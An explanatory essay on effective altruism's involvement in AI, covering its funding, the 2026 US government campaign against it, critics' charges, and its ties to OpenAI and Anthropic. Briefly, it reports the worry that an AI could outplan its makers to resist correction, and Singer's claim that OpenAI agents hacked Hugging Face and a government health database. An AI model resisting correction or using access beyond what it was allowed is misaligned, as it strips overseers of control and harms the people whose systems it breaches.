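# Effective altruism and the AI industry: the charges of hyping AI, capturing its regulation and trying to stop it

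## What is effective altruism, and how did it come to be concerned with AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a loose movement of people who use evidence and reason to find what helps others most, and then do it. It developed among philosophers and students at Oxford from about 2009, and at first it was mostly about choosing charities. Its donors have since paid for malaria nets and campaigns against caging hens. For more than a decade, some have also funded research into how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and this interest has now brought the movement political trouble. Some critics accuse effective altruists of exaggerating AI in ways that benefit the companies that sell it. Others, including US government officials since September 2026, accuse them of wanting to hold AI back.

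The moral idea behind effective altruism is older than the movement. In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone would wade in, even if it ruined a pair of shoes. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, still draws the same conclusion, that people in rich countries routinely fail to save lives in poor ones that cheap bed nets and supplements could save. The Oxford group added that donors should compare charities before giving, because one may save many more lives per dollar than another.

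### The main organisations

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and Nolan and Forlini (2026) trace effective altruism to that year in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Members of Giving What We Can pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people in 116 countries had signed the pledge by the end of 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a working life, followed in 2011. It advises people on careers and now concentrates on AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences, supports local groups and hosts the movement's online forum. CEA counted 25% more people engaging with its programmes in 2025 than in 2024.

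GiveWell started separately in the United States in 2007, when two former hedge-fund analysts began publishing research on which charities do the most good per dollar. Singer says it has directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. In 2025 it supported programmes in 30 countries, and malaria was its largest area (GiveWell, 2026).

The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that instead of hiring their own foundation staff, the couple set up a joint project with GiveWell that grew into Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion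 in 2025, more than $200 million of it from other donors.

### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruists compare whole problems as well as charities, and they ask about scale, neglectedness and tractability. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, puts this in everyday terms: how many people does the work help, is anyone else doing it, and does it work when you test it? 80,000 Hours has popularised a more formal version, a product of three fractions:

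$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The fractions stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The inner terms cancel, so the equation is true by construction, and its result depends entirely on the estimates people put into it. Neglectedness is the easiest part to see. An extra $1 million increases spending by 10% in a field that has $10 million, but by only 0.1% in a field that has $1 billion. When Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety (research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems) in 2015, a small sum could change the field because, Berger recalls, very few philanthropists took the subject seriously.

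The argument that AI was a large problem as well as a neglected one came from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. If future people count, the worst events are those that prevent any from being born. Effective altruists use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten, and the chance from all natural causes together at one in 10,000. These figures are one philosopher's considered guesses, but his ranking of AI above natural risks became popular.

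AI ranks so high because effective altruists worry that people could lose control of it. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people. Training may give such a system goals its makers didn't intend, and a system that can outplan its makers could keep them from correcting the mistake. Nolan and Forlini write that many effective altruists took jobs in AI safety because they believed the technology has a good chance of destroying humanity unless there are reliable methods for keeping such systems obedient.

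Some arithmetic shows both the appeal of this argument and the trouble with it. GiveWell's totals imply a cost of about $4,100 per life saved, so $1 billion would save roughly 243,000 people. If the same $1 billion, spent on AI safety, lowered the probability of human extinction by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive in expectation (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability), more than three times as many as the nets. If the true reduction were one in 100,000, the figure would drop to 80,000 and the nets would save more. The two options break even at about one in 33,000. Counting a trillion people who might live later if humanity survives moves the break-even point to about one in 4 million.

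The standard objection is that nobody can tell one in 33,000 from one in 4 million, because researchers can't test ways of preventing extinction in a trial, as they can with bed nets. And once the stakes include a trillion lives, almost any probability above zero is enough to justify the spending, so the method could justify nearly anything described as a small chance of saving the future. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. The spending could also raise the risk. If the billion has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in 10,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected gain shrinks to 160,000 lives, which is fewer than the nets save. If it is more likely to raise the risk than lower it, the donor would do better not to spend the money.

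Many effective altruists reply that their argument no longer depends on the trillion future people. If the danger is anywhere near Ord's estimate of one in ten and could arrive within years, it threatens people who are alive now. This reply answers the charge of fanaticism fairly well, but it does much less to solve the measurement problem, because a donor who knows the risk is large still doesn't know how much another grant would reduce it.

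AI safety has also become less neglected. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). If the whole field also grew sixfold, the last fraction in the equation would fall to a sixth of its old value, and the others would have to rise to compensate. Berger thinks tractability did rise, because by early 2025 better models had made safety experiments easier, and the field was no longer short of useful research ideas but of money and skilled people. MacAskill (2025) draws a different lesson in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, arguing that the neglected work now lies in other questions about AI, such as whether AI systems have welfare or whether someone could use them to stage a coup,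 and that moving people to those questions generally does more good than adding one more technical safety researcher.

### How the money and the people divide

In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) estimated for Giving What We Can that organisations in or near the movement directed about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Global health still received the most.

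| Who moved the money in 2025 | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | about $2 billion | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Coefficient Giving | about $1 billion | 35% | 50% | 10% | not listed |
| GiveWell | about $490 million | 100% | – | – | – |
| Everyone else | about $490 million | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Moore worked out these rough shares with the help of the chatbot Claude. A few percent fit no category, and several funders supplied no figures. "Catastrophic risks" also covers pandemics, so that column overstates the share for AI. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for AI was about a third of its giving that year. It is also unclear which funders count as part of the movement. A user named Jacco had made an earlier tally of grants, and one of its readers pointed out on the EA Forum that being "an EA funder" is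 a matter of degree, and that much of the money for charities of this kind may come from donors whom no such tally counts.

The 2025 split is probably out of date. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but in August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, as much as it did in all of 2025. This one funder's AI budget for 2026 is therefore about as large as everything the movement gave to global health in 2025. Global health funding is growing too (Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million for causes that GiveWell recommends), so it is unclear whether AI will receive more than global health in 2026, but AI is no longer a minor part of the movement's giving.

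The movement has expected great wealth before, from Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) traces the affair to a lunch he had with MacAskill in 2012. Bankman-Fried became the best-known example of "earning to give", or taking a lucrative job in order to donate the proceeds. FTX set up a fund for long-term causes, including AI safety, and bought a stake in the AI company Anthropic. In November 2022 the exchange went bankrupt with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The grants stopped, and the damage to the movement's reputation has lasted. Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026), for example, explains the philosophy to viewers of a new Netflix series about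 FTX. MacAskill thinks the movement's response made things worse. In his view, core organisations began to consider what was good for the brand, public debate declined, and more people came to see effective altruism as a thing of the past.

The best evidence of members' own priorities is the EA Survey, an online questionnaire run by the research group Rethink Priorities. In the 2019 survey, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future and existential risk. By 2024, when 2,078 people took part, AI risks and global health shared first place. About 70% of those who rated each cause (1,795 to 1,877 people, depending on the cause) called it a top or near-top priority. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave on average 37% to present-day human causes, 35% to longtermist ones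 and 24% to animals.

In the 2024 results, respondents split into camps over whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, with an average close to neutral. A fair number of people therefore seem to back AI work without fully accepting longtermism. But those who rated AI highly gave almost twice as large a share to longtermist causes as those who did not, so the older, longtermist argument remains influential. Priorities also varied with involvement. Highly engaged respondents gave 39% to longtermist causes and 30% to present-day human ones, while less engaged respondents gave 30% and 46%.

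That gap matters because the researchers suspect that less engaged people answer the survey less often, and nobody has a list of effective altruists to sample from. If they are right, the results overstate support for AI work among the wider group of sympathisers. That group is large, as Moore estimates that roughly 86,000 people gave through these organisations in 2025. Turnout has also dropped, from 3,245 people answering the question about gender in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. Of the 2024 respondents, 69% were men, 75% were white and 70% were left-leaning, and their average age was 32, according to figures quoted by Nolan and Forlini.

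### Who counts as an effective altruist

People who write about AI politics often lump effective altruists together with three neighbouring groups. One is the rationalist community, which formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the website LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI under another name in 2000, nine years before Giving What We Can was founded, and the rationalists came to fear AI independently of the charity evaluators. The two groups share an interest in reasoning well. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states their position. Olvera places the book in a wing of AI safety that thinks AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity, calls that wing a loud minority, and notes that MacAskill found its arguments disappointing. Olvera is defending the movement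 and relies on conversations with colleagues, so this judgement is weak evidence of the wing's size, though it is better evidence that the two groups disagree.

The wider AI safety field owes a lot to effective altruist money but has outgrown the movement. Its best-known training programme, MATS, began as a side project of some Stanford students. It started with a $250,000 grant in 2019 from the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and its first cohort had five fellows. Berger writes that it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4–7% of applicants. Olvera says many newcomers to the field join because they care about AI, and that they have no particular interest in effective altruism. MacAskill has seen AI safety groups displace EA groups on university campuses.

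Protest groups such as PauseAI, founded in 2023, are a separate circle. They hold demonstrations and lobby the public for a halt to the training of more powerful systems, a demand on which effective altruists disagree. One person can belong to all of these circles. MacAskill quotes a colleague's list of safety researchers who are at least "EA-adjacent", which includes Yudkowsky, but everyone on it qualified partly by having posted or commented on the EA Forum, which is weak evidence of involvement in the movement.

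Even when these groups are distinguished, the label "effective altruist" has several meanings. It can refer to people who call themselves effective altruists, those who take money from the movement's donors, those who work at one of its organisations, or those who share its views, and each definition covers a different set of people.

Self-description is the strictest of these tests, but people have had good reason to avoid the label since FTX collapsed, and many who once used it now say only that they work on AI safety. Funding is far too broad a test. Coefficient Giving was the earliest major funder of the American campaign to build more housing, and it recently gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after a first conversation. Neither grant is evidence of what the recipients believe. Employment is a clear test at CEA but a contested one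 elsewhere. Torres, a severe critic, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Shared views are also too broad a test. A poll that Nolan and Forlini cite found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and most of them have presumably never thought of themselves as effective altruists.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the hardest person to classify. Moore lists him among those who took the 10% pledge as students, and Torres counts him among the very first effective altruists. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as a key figure of the movement's early days who now denies any link to it. Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) adds that neither he nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Whether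 an effective altruist runs Anthropic therefore depends on whether the test is early involvement or self-identification, and anyone who claims that the movement does or doesn't control the company has to say which test they mean.

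## Who accuses effective altruists of what?

People who attack effective altruism over AI seldom say which of these definitions they are using. Some mean Coefficient Giving and the groups it pays for, some mean Anthropic, and some seem to mean anyone who thinks AI could get out of hand. Between them they make five charges: that effective altruists hype AI, want rules that favour the leading companies, want to halt AI, want governments to take it over, and are too close to the companies to restrain them. The early critics were mostly academics and AI researchers. Investors joined them in 2023, and the US government did in 2026.

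### The charges from 2022 to 2025

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI systems, published "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'" in Wired on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. She argued that rich donors who said they feared AI had funded some of the laboratories racing to build it, while the people whom existing systems were already harming got little attention. Four months later, she made a similar argument with Emily Bender, a linguist who had written a well-known critique of language models with her, and two other colleagues. They were responding to an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's useful proposals, and that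 it directed readers towards imaginary digital minds and away from the conduct of companies.

The hype charge is that warnings of catastrophe exaggerate what AI can do and so help the companies that sell it. Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, gave the charge a longer history in a 2024 paper. They traced the race to build human-level AI to a family of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism, and traced those ideologies to eugenics. Gebru has called the movement "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics". The phrase reappeared in 2026 in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter of a podcast that Bender hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

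The charge of capturing regulation took shape in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked US senators for an agency to license powerful models. Later that month he and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen answered in June with an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World", which compares the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wrong, while bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed down their legal competitors, and the bootleggers got rich. Andreessen cast sincere believers in AI risk as the Baptists and the chief executives as the bootleggers, who would end up as "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". On this account, effective altruists can be sincere and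 still serve the companies' interests.

David Sacks, another venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, and people usually called him the "AI czar". In October of that year he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. Sacks did not name effective altruism in that accusation, but a month later he connected the movement to Anthropic.

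Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is one of the critics who fear that people worried about AI will succeed in stopping it. In a 2023 study he argued that global controls on AI were unwise, and that pauses and bans were largely futile because rival countries would never keep to them. That November, OpenAI directors with ties to effective altruism helped to remove Altman for a few days, which gave opponents of AI safety their best-known example of effective altruists obstructing AI development.

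Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, helped to found "effective accelerationism" under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The movement wants AI built as fast as possible, and its name parodies effective altruism. Verdon has argued since 2023 that fear of AI gives governments and a few favoured companies an excuse to take control of it. Critics who follow this line accuse effective altruists of wanting AI nationalised. They often repeat a story Andreessen told in December 2024, in which Biden administration officials informed him that AI was a technology the government would "completely control". Andreessen was criticising the officials. Sacks made the link to effective altruism by including former Biden officials in the network of alarmists he describes.

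The last of the five charges comes from people who fear AI as much as any effective altruist does. They think the movement has too many friends, employees and investments inside the AI companies to be willing to oppose them. Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, raised a related question in December 2022 when she asked why people who expected a disaster had given so little thought to "not building the doom machine". Rob Bensinger of MIRI and the critic Connor Williams make the charge directly. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay debated on LessWrong, makes the harsher argument that the doomers inspired the AI laboratories in the first place by spreading the belief in superintelligence.

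In November 2025 Sacks combined several of these accusations when he blamed the public's distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a supposed $1 billion network of effective altruist billionaires. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) explains that Sacks was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. Weiss-Blatt counted hundreds of them and traced much of their money to four donors: Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She concluded that the groups were a top-down movement with no grassroots. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

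Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that it paid for nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular blog on effective altruism, said that most people who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He also thought that some wealthy people taking a risk seriously was no reason to dismiss it.

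### The year of the campaign

By February 2026 the complaint had reached the cabinet. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unlimited use of its models, citing mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted access for every lawful purpose. He declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", which he renamed "defective altruism". He thought a private company was trying to seize a veto over military operations, a grievance that doesn't fit neatly under any of the five charges. His words came out of this contract dispute, but Nolan and Forlini quote them alongside government posts from September, seven months later, which makes them look like part of the later campaign.

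The Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter didn't side with Hegseth, but it was no less critical of Anthropic. It told readers not to glorify the company for standing up to the Pentagon, citing its alignment with effective altruists as one reason.

In May the suspicion extended to conservatives. Amy Kremer, a longtime supporter of Trump, was campaigning for careful regulation of AI through a group called Humans First. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) raised the possibility that she was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Sacks agreed with the suspicious reading, and shared a blog post by the writer Jordan Schachtel about how the "Effective Altruist Machine" had infiltrated the right. A member of Humans First who is both a conservative and an effective altruist described Sacks's post with some anger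 on the EA Forum, in a thread called *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic early in September turned these attacks into a government campaign. He wrote a series of posts warning that people inside the industry believe AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. The posts drew more than 150 million views, and within days the heads of several leading companies were calling for slower development.

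Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, gave the first notable reply from the Pentagon on 10 September. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) presents it as a response to rising fears about AI in general. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Michael told a defence industry conference in Washington that Coxon had packed every current fear, from data centres to unemployment, into one well-written post. Michael thought free markets, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could limit the harms. He also said the department had by then moved about 90% of its classified AI work to suppliers other than Anthropic. A California court had ruled for Anthropic in its dispute with the department over the supply-chain designation, and a second case was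 pending in a federal appeals court.

Sacks and the other hosts of *All-In*, a podcast popular with technology investors, suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. They connected it to the approaching midterm elections and to the competition leading companies face from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Trump joined in on Monday 14 September with a run of posts on his network, Truth Social. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He listed fear of AI alongside the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stirring it up. He also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. That day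 he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview at the podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that the robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

None of the remarks Basu quotes mentions effective altruism. The Pentagon named the movement around the same time, when it posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and promised that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT". News reports generally credit the post to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that the account belongs to Michael's research and engineering office, not to Hegseth. Michael then went on Fox News and blamed calls for AI safety on a "deep-rooted ideology" that he found "pretty dystopian". Gyauch-Lewis (2026),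 in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, calls the post seemingly unprompted and says the feud began with it, though Michael had publicly disputed Coxon's warning a few days earlier.

Sacks kept commenting all week. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that "this is becoming a panic" and that it was the developers' job to make their products safe. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that by 16 September he was calling the panic a political ploy for the major players and suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. On 17 September, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported for the news site Semafor that the administration was running a social media campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. The Pentagon's post was one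 of the campaign's images.

In the week of 21 September, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House, and Axios obtained a copy. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo's author is a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. In November, the news agency AFP nonetheless called it "a White House memo" in the article that eNCA carried.

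The memo's author says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names both Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network. A passage headed "The Anthropic knot" covers the family's connections, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. Much of the rest has little to do with AI policy. The author writes that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The mention of shrimp refers to some effective altruists' concern for the welfare of farmed shrimp. The author also mentions Bankman-Fried, and brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without tying any of these three to the Amodeis. The people around Trump whom Curi and Caputo interviewed regarded Dario Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety.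 Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting with the president on the ground that "Dario's a little too weird".

The campaign's motives were partly economic. Nolan and Forlini write that the administration feared losing ground to China, and feared that slower AI development would bring down a stock market lifted by AI shares. They think the attacks on effective altruism were meant to discredit public worry about AI before Congress could legislate in response. They add that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, but the single poll they cite can't show a change.

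Effective altruists had critics on both the left and the right. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and "dangerous". The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult", and the conservative Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". On 12 October Gyauch-Lewis argued from the left in The New Republic that the Silicon Valley elite had embraced effective altruism because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy" they wanted to build. One EA Forum user had seen influencers on X call effective altruists "CCP stooges", after the Chinese Communist Party. Another had seen threads on Bluesky, a rival network with a more left-wing audience, that accused them of doing the bidding of Elon Musk and big tech.

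### How the movement replied

Effective altruists first argued about whether to reply at all. The conservative member of Humans First wrote in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* that this was the worst public relations crisis in the movement's history, worse than FTX, and asked where its big organisations had gone. Others wanted to ignore the attacks because they thought Trump would lose interest and a reply would only draw more of them. One reader used visits to the Wikipedia article on effective altruism to gauge public interest, and found it was lower than during the OpenAI board crisis and much lower than when FTX collapsed. The original poster objected that people who get their opinions from influencers on X don't look things up on Wikipedia first, which is a fair point against using page views to measure hostility.

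The media manager of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said in the thread that the team was taking the situation seriously. Another participant estimated that CEA had spent $800,000 to $900,000 on marketing and communications in 2025, about 4% of its budget, and thought the share should be 10% to 15%. One user suspected that some effective altruists were pleased to have Trump as an enemy shortly before elections his party would probably lose, since young left-leaning people are easier to recruit. The poster called that a very bad strategy for a movement that had spent 15 years trying to stay nonpartisan. A few members took the slogan seriously and published a "Declaration of Effective Americanism", whose supporters hold that the two ideas are compatible.

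The most combative public reply came on 20 October from Peter Singer, who called the attacks bad faith. He said the movement's donors had paid to save hundreds of thousands of lives, while the administration had cut foreign aid, which, according to research he cites, has probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He argued that effective altruists had been right to warn a decade earlier that AI systems might not do as people wished. He said that in recent weeks OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database. Singer added that he was not a doomer and believed AI could go well.

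He answers the accusation that the danger is a hoax, but his case is less effective against critics who accept some danger and object to the rules that effective altruists propose for it. One of his readers, Vasant Dhar, worried instead that the effective altruists who run technology companies confuse most people by alternating between promises of utopia and warnings.

In October 2026 The Economist put effective altruism on its cover as "this century's biggest idea". Singer also cites the magazine's reporting for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. That doesn't show that most people support effective altruism, because the claim covers only those who know about it, and people who learn about it may be unusually sympathetic.

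The organisations had settled on a calmer tone by mid-October, when AFP visited the movement's conference in New York for a report that eNCA published on 9 November. Zachary Robinson, who runs CEA, said the ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that the movement should explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity. He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health has received much more money for many years. His claim about funding fits the totals up to 2025 but may not hold for 2026. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

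Anthropic has responded by distancing itself from the movement. Besides the Amodeis' denials, Curi and Caputo quote Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic trains its models on, as saying that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization".

### Motive, conduct and effect

These replies and the charges often address different points because each accusation combines up to three claims, about why effective altruists act, what they do, and what results. In Andreessen's Prohibition story, for example, the Baptists have good motives and openly campaign for a law, but the law enriches criminals. Proving the Baptists sincere would not defend them against the charge that the law had bad effects. Trump's question about why companies would ask for rules that could cripple them is only about motive, and even a full answer wouldn't show whether the rules were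 good.

The three also need different evidence. Conduct is the easiest to check, because grants, bills and public statements leave a record. People seldom write down a discreditable motive, so an accuser has to infer it from private messages, financial interests, or choices that involved a sacrifice. Effects are harder still to establish, because they depend on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. The poll that Sacks cited, for example, compares China with the United States, but the two countries differ in many ways besides the spending of effective altruist donors. A better test would compare Americans who had encountered the donors' messages with similar Americans who had not.

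| Charge | Claim about motive | Claim about conduct | Claim about effect | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They hype AI | They warn of catastrophe to make AI look powerful and valuable | They describe abilities and dangers that AI doesn't have | The warnings bring AI companies customers, investors or prestige | Private messages and shareholdings; old forecasts set against what AI later did; experiments on how buyers and investors react to warnings |
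| They seek rules that favour leading companies | They want particular companies to win | They draft, fund or lobby for rules that small rivals can't afford to follow | The rules reduce competition | Financial ties; the text of bills, including who is exempt; which companies lobbied for and against; compliance costs and the number of new entrants |
| They want to halt AI | They oppose the technology itself, or American leadership in it | They fund or campaign for pauses and bans | AI development slows, or China overtakes the United States | Surveys of members; grant records and policy papers; the pace of AI progress before and after any restriction |
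| They want AI nationalised | They want the state to hold the power that AI brings | They propose government ownership or direct control | Governments take over companies or their main projects | Published proposals and advice to officials; who influenced any takeover that happens |
| They are too close to the companies | They protect their friends, jobs or investments | They stay quiet, or take company posts, when they should object | The companies face less pressure than they otherwise would | Career and funding records; cases where insiders objected or resigned, and what it cost them; how companies behaved with and without such critics |

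## What money, jobs and control connect the movement to AI companies?

Several of these charges assume that effective altruists profit from AI companies or have power over them. A shareholder can profit from a company without having a say in running it, and an adviser can have considerable influence without owning shares. Control is stronger than either, because it is the power to choose a company's leaders and enforce that choice. In 2023 four directors of OpenAI, two of them close to effective altruism, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

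### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years, to OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old. Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

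Open Philanthropy gave the money mainly to get Karnofsky a role inside OpenAI. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the work that $30 million would pay for. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, organisations at the front of the research would influence the outcome far more than groups that only studied the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best examples of such leading organisations. From inside one of them, Karnofsky could argue for more safety research, and the subject would gain standing in the wider field.

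Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers to assess the two organisations. Two of the advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships at the end of its write-up, so readers could discount the recommendation, but the advice still wasn't independent. OpenAI staff also reviewed the write-up before publication.

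Critics quickly noticed the grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement more than the money. Still, Open Philanthropy supplied around a fifth of what OpenAI raised as a non-profit, based on OpenAI's later statement that it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

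It is much harder to say what the seat achieved. A contributor to the EA Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but conceded that it is difficult to establish what difference any one director makes. The account is plausible, but an anonymous recollection is weak evidence of influence. Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021. By then the Amodeis and several colleagues had left to found Anthropic, a competitor, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, was its president.

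### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Two of the four had clear ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then joined a Georgetown University research centre that it funded. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed CEA and 80,000 Hours. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Neither had comparable ties, and Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without them.

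The decision lasted less than a week. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor. During those days the board approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. Altman then returned as chief executive, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

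Many people in the industry concluded that effective altruists had tried to destroy OpenAI to slow AI down, but the directors' own account is mostly about Altman's honesty. In a 2024 podcast, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board over a paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

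The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review found that Altman was fired because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not made removal necessary. OpenAI released only that summary, and it had an obvious interest in closing the matter. Still, the review agrees with the directors who fired Altman that the main issue was trust. Safety was one of the subjects on which they felt misled. The approach to Amodei best fits the suspicious reading, though a board that had just lost its chief executive might also have called a former head of research at the company for ordinary reasons.

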